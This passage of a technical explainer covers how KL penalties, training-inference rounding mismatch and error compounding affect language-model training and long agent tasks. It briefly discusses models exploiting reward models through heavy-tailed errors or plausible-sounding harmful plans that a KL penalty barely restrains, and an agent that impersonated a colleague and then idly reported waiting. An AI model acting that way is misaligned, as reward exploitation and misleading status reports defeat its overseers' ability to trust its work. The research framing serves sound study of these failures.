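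where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy makes no answer more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference does. That is a factor of about 2.7 for $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. The penalty then works somewhat like a quantilizer.

The cap disappears if rewards have no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reference produces an answer with an undeserved reward of at least $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. An undeserved reward of 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. Raising this probability to 1% adds 10 points to the average reward and about 0.15 nats to the divergence.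 If the undeserved reward is a million, the agent can gain the same 10 points by producing such an answer once in 100,000 times, which adds only 0.0003 nats. The agent can therefore reach any average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while its answers are hardly better than before.

If the probability falls as $e^{-t}$ instead, gaining these 10 points takes about 10 nats of deviation at either size. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors have such light tails and are independent of an answer's true quality, weakening the penalty can improve true quality without limit, as long as true quality is itself unbounded.

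The weakness comes from KL itself, so a KL penalty on occupancy has it too. The chi-squared divergence from the insulin experiments is much harder to exploit this way. Raising an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored tens of thousands of random or generated texts, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched directly for texts with unusually high rewards. Giving the best of these texts as 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of deviation and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find a text with a higher reward, since there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts.

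This result is less reassuring than it seems, because errors are probably not independent of quality. Texts that exploit the reward model may be bad for the same reason they score well. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked. The silent teacher example doesn't depend on heavy tails, since no single reply could earn more than 1.

### Have bizarre solutions become rarer?

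*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, an online discussion, gives a more optimistic view. It begins with a well-known thought experiment about a machine that achieves any stated goal. Someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it gets her out by blowing up the building. The opening post argues that such solutions were common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s but have been uncommon since language models became dominant.

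The post suggests that training methods may be part of the reason. Since about 2015, the most widely used ones have limited how much each update changes the probabilities of actions. If carrying the mother through the front door has worked in training and leaving her inside has not, the model will mostly learn to carry her out. It is unlikely to try explosives unless something similar has already succeeded. But the post presents this as an impression, without measurements, and says the real cause might be scale or learning from human text. It also concedes that limiting changes in outcomes would be better than limiting changes in actions.

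One reply is that the penalty acts mostly on sentences, keeping the text from turning into gibberish but doing little to restrain long-term plans. A model can still exploit its reward blatantly, in well-written paragraphs that lead naturally to the conclusion that it should.

The arithmetic of KL supports this reply. If the reference would write the opening sentence of a harmful plan one time in a thousand, writing it every time adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence. If the rest of the plan is an ordinary continuation of that sentence, it adds almost nothing more, even over tens of thousands of tokens. The penalty can still prevent plans that the reference would never begin or that look strange at every step. Learning from human text has therefore probably made some bizarre solutions rarer, but a KL penalty seems much less likely to stop a harmful plan that sounds reasonable.

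### Do current training methods keep the penalty?

Whether training uses a KL penalty now depends largely on where the reward comes from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes the penalty as typical of RLHF. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that a learned reward model is reliable only near the texts it trained on, so the policy has to stay near them too. This reason is weaker when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. The paper suggests that the penalty may then be unnecessary and could even hold the model back.

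In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty made little difference to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy on five math problem sets was 41.5% before training, 53.4% after training with the penalty and 54.0% without it. But in *Tool-Adaptive LLM Reranker* (2026), which trains models to rank search results, a model trained without the penalty lost some of its language ability and factual knowledge.

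Lambert reports that several recent systems for long tasks that use tools have dropped the penalty. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the published methods for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 don't use a reference policy. When Lambert and colleagues trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set the penalty to zero.

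A model may stay fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to find solutions with a small KL divergence from the original, while supervised training can end up much further away. Models trained with reinforcement learning also forget less of what they knew. But according to Lambert, the paper's measure averages over the original model's outputs, which makes it insensitive to new behaviour. If training raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 9.5%, the divergence measured this way can be as low as 0.1 nats, compared with 1 nat when averaged over the new model's outputs.

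Some methods keep the penalty but move the reference. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with a newer version of the model so the model can keep improving. This considerably weakens the limit on how likely rare events can become. A single budget of 2 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 18%. Two stages of 1 nat each, with a new reference in between, can raise it to 9.5% and then to 68%, and a third stage can make the event certain.

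Lambert sees developers focusing less on how far the model in training has moved from the original model, and more on how far it differs from the copy that generates its practice runs. The model and the copy can differ because they run on different software or because the copy is a few updates old. In TMax, training was stable when runs had fewer than five turns but became increasingly unstable beyond ten.

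## Two copies of one language model that differ only in rounding

Language models often train on text that another copy of the model wrote, so it matters how much the two copies differ. Even if their weights are identical, rounding can cause them to assign slightly different probabilities to the next token. This is about the smallest per-step difference found in practice.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

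Most language models calculate in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. In this format, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 together and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1, because each small number is rounded away on its own. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example. A model performs an enormous number of such additions for each token, so their order slightly affects the probabilities.

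The order of additions depends on the *kernels*, small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics chip. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that the kernels used for generating text give the same result every time for the same input. But a server processes many users' requests together, and the kernels change the order of additions depending on how many requests there are. So the answer one person gets can depend on how many other people are using the chatbot.

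In training, the two copies also run on different software. An *inference engine* writes texts one token at a time, using kernels built for speed. A *training engine* processes each finished text all at once and works out how to change the weights. The inference engine may store some numbers in 8 bits. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) adds that the two engines may round at different points in the calculation.

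The differences can be much larger in *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and send each token to the few that score highest. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and later calculations then differ by far more than rounding. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two engines token by token in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. The differences stayed close to zero in a model without experts. Most were also small in a mixture-of-experts model, but a few were very large, especially where the engines had chosen different experts in many layers.

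### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

A language model can give different texts for the same prompt even at *temperature zero*, where it always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting to a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an openly available model, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

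All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical throughout. In a test with a smaller model, those kernels raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

Picking the most probable token can turn a small difference in probability into a different action. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave the next word a 49.75% probability of being "know" and 43.91% of being "have". Another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Despite these similar probabilities, at temperature zero the two runs choose different words with certainty, so their total variation distance at that token is 1. They then continue from different texts.

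### Different texts, similar average scores

The first difference between the Feynman texts hardly matters, since Queens is part of New York City. Mathematics problems make it easier to check whether a different text leads to a different outcome. Yuan and colleagues tested several models at temperature zero on 12 hardware set-ups, which differed in chip type, number of chips and number of requests processed together.

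When one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered 500 problems under different set-ups, more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere, but its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point. On 30 harder competition problems, the standard deviation was 9 points, about what it would be if a fair coin decided whether the model solved each problem. Rounding can therefore determine whether a model solves a particular hard problem.

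Differences in rounding don't seem to make models consistently better or worse. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem at a higher temperature and averaged the results, the standard deviation between set-ups fell to 0.4 points. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three number formats on the same competition problems. A small model scored 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in the more precise FP16 and 28.4% in the still more precise FP32. Rounding changes the outcomes of individual runs but hardly changes the probabilities of those outcomes, as with random nudges to a chaotic system.

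### Learning from another policy's texts

These differences can build up during training. In reinforcement learning, the inference engine's copy writes texts, a program scores them, and the training engine changes the weights to make the better choices more likely. The data come from one policy, the *rollout policy*, but are used to improve another. Li and colleagues address this problem in their paper on trust region masking, and trace the theory to Kakade and Langford (2002) and Schulman and colleagues (2015).

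The theory starts from the *performance difference identity*. Let $\mu$ be the rollout policy, $\pi$ the new policy and $J$ the average reward. The *advantage* of a choice is the reward to expect if one makes that choice and $\mu$ does the rest, minus the reward to expect if $\mu$ makes that choice too. Then

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\text{states }\pi\text{ reaches}}\,[\text{advantage of }\pi\text{'s choice at step }t].$$

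This follows from the relay argument in the DAgger proof. If $\pi$ takes the first few steps and $\mu$ takes the rest, letting $\pi$ take one more step changes the expected reward by exactly the advantage of its choice at that step. Adding up these changes over all steps gives the full difference in expected reward between $\pi$ and $\mu$.

The recorded data contain the states that $\mu$ reaches, not those that $\pi$ reaches. Training therefore uses the same sum over $\mu$'s states, which gives only a *predicted* gain.

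Suppose a courier takes the canal path on 1% of rides, and on those rides always turns correctly at the lock and arrives on time. On the main road the courier is on time for only half the rides, so the overall on-time rate is 50.5%. A new policy always takes the canal path but turns correctly at the lock only 20% of the time. In the rides recorded under the old policy, the on-time rate on the canal path is 49.5 points above the overall rate. The new policy's mistakes would lower the on-time rate by 80 points among rides that pass the lock, but only 1% of the recorded rides do, so the mistakes reduce the predicted gain by just 0.8 points, to 48.7. In reality, every ride now passes the lock, and the on-time rate falls by 30.5 points, to 20%.

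Suppose the new policy takes the canal path on 2% of rides and turns correctly 99% of the time. The predicted gain is 0.49 points and the true gain is 0.48. The prediction is reliable because the new policy still reaches nearly the same states as the old one. A *trust region* is a limit on how much the new policy may differ from the old one, chosen to keep the prediction reliable enough to guarantee an improvement.

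### Error bounds for 4,096 tokens

How close do the policies have to be? Li and colleagues limit the prediction error by

$$|\text{true gain}-\text{predicted gain}|\le 4\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest total variation distance at any token, and $s_t$ is the total variation distance between the partial texts that the two policies have written before step $t$. Both factors have to be there. If $\pi$ chose exactly as $\mu$ does, there would be no advantage to predict, and if the partial texts had the same distribution, the prediction would be exact.

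The paper's example has 4,096 tokens, a reward between 0 and 1, and a KL divergence $\delta$ of at most 0.0001 nats at any token. By Pinsker's inequality, $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.0071. The bounds differ mainly in how they limit $s_t$.

| Limit on $s_t$ | Resulting bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling: $(t-1)\varepsilon$ | $T(T-1)\delta$ | 1,677 |
| KL added up so far: $\sqrt{(t-1)\delta/2}$ | $\tfrac43\,T^{1.5}\delta$ | 35 |
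| KL of the whole text, $K=0.01$: $\sqrt{K/2}$ | $2T\sqrt{\delta K}$ | 8.2 |

The coupling limit, which gives the classical bound, grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and the KL limit grows with the square root of that number. Their sums over the text therefore grow as $T^2$ and $T^{1.5}$ respectively. The last bound uses the same limit on $s_t$ at every step, so it grows in proportion to $T$ as long as $K$ stays fixed.

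A bound of 1,677 is useless when the reward can't exceed 1, and 8.2 is still too large. Using measured total variation distances instead of Pinsker's inequality can lower the bound to 4.1, if the distance is at most 0.005 at any token and 0.05 for whole texts. An update is certain to help only if its predicted gain exceeds the bound. The true gain can't exceed 1, so a predicted gain above 4.1 would be far too high.

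The figure of 8.2 also depends on the policies agreeing almost perfectly at most tokens. If they differed by 0.0001 nats at every token, the KL of the whole text would be 0.41 instead of 0.01, and the last formula would give 52. The $T^{1.5}$ bound would then be the best of the three. That bound is below 1 only for texts shorter than about 380 tokens, or at 4,096 tokens if $\delta$ is below about 0.000003.

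Another bound in the paper replaces one of the two worst-case factors with the average deviation at each position. If the average total variation distance were 0.0001 per token and the worst case stayed the same, this bound would be about 0.5. The bound can therefore be useful for copies that nearly always agree.

Replacing one copy with the other can be safe even when the error bounds are large. If the total variation distance between their whole texts is 0.05, their average rewards can differ by at most 0.05. The bounds of 4.1 and 8.2 concern whether training can rely on its predictions, which is harder to guarantee.

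### Why a small average is not enough

All these bounds use the largest deviation at any token, which can't be determined from the average. Li and colleagues prove that no formula can bound the largest per-token KL from the total alone, using their example of two policies that differ only in one rare state.

Rare large deviations can dominate a training update because the standard correction for the mismatch, *importance weighting*, multiplies each token's effect on the update by its probability in the training engine divided by its probability in the inference engine. Yu and colleagues compared the odds that the two engines gave to each chosen token in a trained mixture-of-experts model. The ratio of the odds averaged about 7, but its square averaged more than 9 million.

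Trust region masking leaves a whole text out of the update if the KL at any token exceeds a threshold. Removing only that token would leave the two policies just as far apart. A limit on the largest deviation can still miss steady drift, since 0.04 nats at each of 4,096 tokens stays under a threshold of 0.05 but adds up to 164 nats. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, a threshold of 0.05 on the largest deviation kept training stable, and so did a threshold of 0.001 on the average. When Li and colleagues doubled both thresholds, neither kept training stable on its own, but the two together did.

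The guarantee doesn't explain this success. With a threshold of 0.05 and 4,096 tokens, the bound would rise from 35 to about 2,600. The guarantee also requires every text the rollout policy could write to pass the threshold, and then masking would remove nothing. Masking probably helps by removing the texts that would distort the update most. It also removes long texts more often. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, masking rejects about 34% of texts with 4,096 tokens and 81% of those with 16,384.

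### Collapses in training

Useless bounds don't imply that training will fail, so we need experiments to find out. Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics in three ways. Without correction for the mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through, about when the KL between the two engines spiked. Training went smoothly when the team made the engines agree exactly. It also went smoothly with importance weighting, although the KL stayed around 0.001. At that KL, the classical bound for texts of 4,096 tokens is above 16,000.

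*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine that gives exactly the same probabilities as the training engine. In one comparison, two training runs of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model differed only in the inference engine. The training reward reached 0.753 with VeXact, but with an ordinary engine it rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255.

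The same team trained a smaller model with a method that compares each token's new probability with its old one. The old probabilities can come from either engine, and training failed with both. When the training engine recalculated them, the usual estimates of average KL stayed nearly flat for about 700 updates, although the reward was already falling. The mismatch between the engines was skewing the updates, and it affected tokens from low-scoring answers more than those from high-scoring ones. When the team used the inference engine's probabilities instead, the KL estimates rose noticeably and the reward fell to about 0.4. The team's explanation for this second failure is that training improves the policy as the training engine computes it, and that part of this improvement depends on rounding that doesn't occur in the inference engine. In a brief check of the first ten updates, 17.3%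 of token probabilities moved opposite to the direction the reward implied, compared with none when the team used VeXact. If this explanation is right, training can turn random rounding errors into a deviation in a consistent direction.

### Masking, number formats and other fixes

Qi and colleagues tested several fixes on 1,460 mathematics problems. They chose problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time before training, so a good training method should bring the model's accuracy on them close to 100%. They ran the BF16 methods in two software frameworks.

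| Method | Highest training accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, no correction | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| BF16, capped importance weights for each token | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| BF16, masking of whole texts | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 | 99% | Stable |

FP16 also has 16 bits, but it uses more of them for precision and fewer for the range of sizes it can represent. Using FP16 made the mismatch over whole texts about 24 times smaller. Training in BF16 also became stable when the inference engine used 32-bit numbers, but generating texts then took nearly three times as long.

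However, the mismatch doesn't always cause a collapse. Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics and tested them on five sets of problems. Even without correction, all three ended slightly above their starting scores.

| Average score | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
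| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Their own correction | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

FP16 barely helped here, perhaps because greater precision makes the engines less likely to choose different experts but doesn't prevent it. The correction by Yu and colleagues caps importance weights more tightly for tokens that the training engine gives a high probability. In these runs, the mismatch mainly reduced how much the models learned.

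The best fix also depends on where the mismatch comes from. The inference engine's copy may be several updates old as well as round differently. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested the two effects separately by training a 600-million-parameter model on a number puzzle for 40 updates. With matching copies, the model reached 46.5% accuracy. When the inference engine used 8-bit numbers, it reached 26.4% without correction and 46.5% with *score centering*, which subtracts the mismatch's average effect on each update. When the inference copy never received any updates, the model reached 0.2% without correction, 12.2% with score centering, and 32.0% with both score centering and importance weighting.

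Li, Zhou and Lan explain that the rounding gap stayed about the same during training, whereas an outdated copy falls further behind with every update, and the resulting bias makes later updates worse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that the rounding gap is constant and proposes halving the update size at regular intervals. Both may be right, because the 40-update runs were short enough to avoid collapse. In Qi and colleagues' longer runs, the mismatch grew before each collapse until some tokens had a probability near 1 in one engine and near 0 in the other, though both used the same weights.

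## A language model carrying out thousands of simple steps

Rounding changes individual texts but has little effect on their average quality. In a long chain of steps, a single error can do more harm because every later result may depend on it. The reference policy here carries out every step correctly, so the per-step deviation is the model's error rate.

### The argument that long tasks must fail

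Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability $e$, whatever happened before, and never corrects an error. It then completes $n$ steps without a mistake with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

The same formula gave the chance that the two couriers agree at every junction. With an error rate of 1% per step, the probability of making no errors is 37% over 100 steps and 0.004% over 1,000.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this formula in 2023 to argue against language models that write one token at a time. He reasoned that if every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the chance that the answer is correct falls exponentially with its length.

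Errors need not accumulate if a model can notice and repair them. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and a 10% chance at each later step of repairing it, then it is on the right track about 91% of the time, whether it has taken 100 steps or 100,000. But some errors can't be repaired. An agent can rewrite a faulty line of code but can't take back an email it has sent. The feasible length of a task therefore depends on how recoverable the errors are as well as on how often they occur.

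Even without repair, the formula has a more hopeful side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to calculate how many steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success:

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)}.$$

If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps at an error rate of 1% per step, 693 at 0.1% and 6,931 at 0.01%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement on a test of single steps, but it makes the task the model can complete with the same chance of success about ten times as long.

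### Adding up numbers from a list

A model can fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, plans badly or makes mistakes carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues wanted to test only the last of these, so they supplied the knowledge and the plan. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

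The tested models came from the openly available Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half of the runs were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce such a drop. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although most of the smaller ones could also do a single turn almost perfectly.

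However, the error rate rose as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues measured this by scoring each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

### How a model's errors lead to more errors

Accuracy might fall because the transcript gets longer, or because it accumulates the model's own errors. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, which they attribute to length. Accuracy fell further as they increased the share of wrong answers in the history.

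The paper calls this second effect *self-conditioning*. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. The effect resembles covariate shift because the model's own mistakes produce the histories it handles badly.

Larger scale largely removed the effect of length over 100 turns but did not help with the effect of earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, yet their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

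Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning stayed equally accurate at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. The second is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. The models' written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing earlier turns from the transcript also reduced self-conditioning in models that don't reason, which supports the second explanation. Prompting such models to reason step by step or to check their answers did not remove self-conditioning.

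Self-conditioning means that errors in a model's history make further errors more likely, so it can't cause the first mistake in a run. If a single mistake ruins the task, self-conditioning doesn't change the success rate. It matters when a task tolerates some errors or lets the model correct them. Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in three more realistic tests of agents.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once, asked for the total, and looked for the longest list on which each model was right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tested managed no more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. All these models date from 2025. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate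 was about one in 10,000 per word. Numbers can be added in any order, so a model could split a long list into groups, which it couldn't do if each step depended on the one before.

### Does an AI agent have a half-life?

Unlike the steps in this test, those of a real software project vary, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

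Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's first results, which came from 170 tasks: the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Survival analysts call this a *constant hazard*. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% time horizon would be the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

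Ord's model fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% time horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. The model fitted human results less well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to 0.4% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%.

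In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had let the hazard vary with task length, and a declining hazard fit best for every model. Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents would then do better on very long tasks than a half-life implies, but worse on short ones. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20, so nobody can yet tell from these data how long a task an agent can complete almost every time.

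Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this kind of curve can't show whether the hazard declines during a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a declining hazard, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The average success rate is 47% on tasks that take 100 minutes and 44% on tasks that take 200. The hazard seems to have almost disappeared, although it is constant within every task. At both lengths the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so nearly all its successes are on easy ones.

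Zhao solves this by comparing repeated runs of the same task. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a 100-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at a 200-minute task of the same kind, because both require 200 minutes without a failure. In the example, the probability is 44% either way. Two short runs are more likely to both succeed than one long run is if the hazard rises during a task, and less likely if it falls. The comparison works for any mixture of difficulties, provided the mixture is the same at every length.

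Zhao applied this test to two overlapping releases of METR's data, with 41,629 and 24,008 runs. It showed no clear evidence of a declining hazard for any model. In the older release, comparisons between runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer release, the same comparison showed a rising hazard for three of the five leading models with enough data, but a version of the test limited to tasks that people had timed showed one for none of ten models. A rising hazard could mean that errors compound, or that a task which takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Distinguishing between these explanations would require tests that run the same task at several lengths, as the running total does.

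### METR's latest measurements

METR's time horizon estimates have grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure is very uncertain because the model solved most of METR's tasks, including some of the hardest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

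METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still do worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgment.

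These figures don't translate into an error rate per step, because they measure task length in human hours. They also provide little information about high reliability. METR (2026) points out that its 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as its 50% horizon, so it is not an independent estimate. Better performance on the hardest tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon.

### A million moves without an error

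Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab got a small language model to carry out more than a million steps in a row without a mistake (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading models that wrote out the whole solution had mostly failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

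The team's system, MAKER, makes a new call to the model for every move. Each call gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats each call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.

The effect of the voting rule follows from a simple symmetry. Suppose there is one right answer, with probability $1-e$, and one wrong answer, with probability $e$. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by a lead of $k$, and swap right and wrong throughout. The wrong answer now wins, and the sequence is less likely by a factor of $(e/(1-e))^k$. The same holds for every winning sequence, so the probability that the right answer wins is

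$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{e}{1-e}\right)^k}.$$

The table shows what this implies for the whole puzzle if votes are independent.

| Lead required | Chance of no error in the puzzle, if 0.1% of votes are wrong | Chance of no error, if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 | 35% | almost 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

Each additional vote by which the winning answer must lead makes an error at any one step roughly 100 or 1,000 times rarer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. MAKER solved the puzzle perfectly with a required lead of three votes, using GPT-4.1 mini, a model without extended reasoning.

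The calculation fails if different calls tend to make the same mistake. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, some steps were much harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers, such as unusually long ones, reduced these shared errors. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, and shorter ones about 0.1% of the time.

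The Towers of Hanoi suited this method unusually well. The prompt contained a correct strategy, so the model didn't have to find one. The next move depends only on the position of the disks and the last move, so a call needs no transcript of earlier steps and self-conditioning can't arise. Every step has exactly one right answer, and a program can check whether two answers match. Few tasks are this easy to divide into steps, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how to find a good division automatically.

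MAKER also benefits from voting on single moves instead of complete answers. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote over answers to their whole adding task, the models could handle only slightly longer lists. With a 1% error rate per step and 1,000 steps, only about one complete answer in 23,000 is right throughout, so a vote among complete answers would rarely include a correct one. No vote helps against a mistake that the model makes more often than not, because adding votes then makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

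### Steady decay or a few decisive errors?

Agents that search the web, write code or serve customers take steps that vary, and researchers have begun reading their runs to find where they go wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the earliest error that led to the failure. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

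They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting is sensible after asking a question, so counting errors in those 81 turns would not show what went wrong.

An early first error does not rule out a constant error rate. If errors occurred at random moments, averaging 3.7 per run, the median first error in a failed run would also come 18% of the way through. The annotator, Anthropic's model Claude, had instructions to look for the earliest fault, and many runs were only about ten steps long. The ignored evidence is a better argument against simple decay, because it means the agents missed opportunities to recover.

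In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude instead that runs fail through an accumulation of small mistakes, not a single one. Their evidence is 1,000 runs in which human experts labelled every step. In a test with long customer conversations, 48% of the steps in failed runs were wrong, compared with 8% in successful runs. But under their labelling rule, every step that depends on an earlier error also counts as wrong until the agent corrects it, so one bad decision can produce many wrong steps in a row. The successful runs are more informative, because they averaged 12.6 steps, which means a typical one contained about one wrong step and still succeeded, whereas the formula $(1-e)^n$ would count it as a failure.

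Errors also tend to cluster. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, reconstructed the task state implied by an agent's actions at each step and compared it with the true state. In a simulated retail service, errors were more clustered than independent errors would be. In other tasks, agents kept taking valid actions after their picture of the task had become wrong. In simulated household tasks, however, agents could often drop wrong beliefs easily.

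Longer tasks may also produce different kinds of error. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in four areas by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models. Success fell as the tasks got longer, and bad plans and forgotten instructions came to dominate the failures. A fixed chance of slipping at each step would, by itself, produce only more failures of the same kinds. A language model labelled the causes of most failures, but its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 40 runs.

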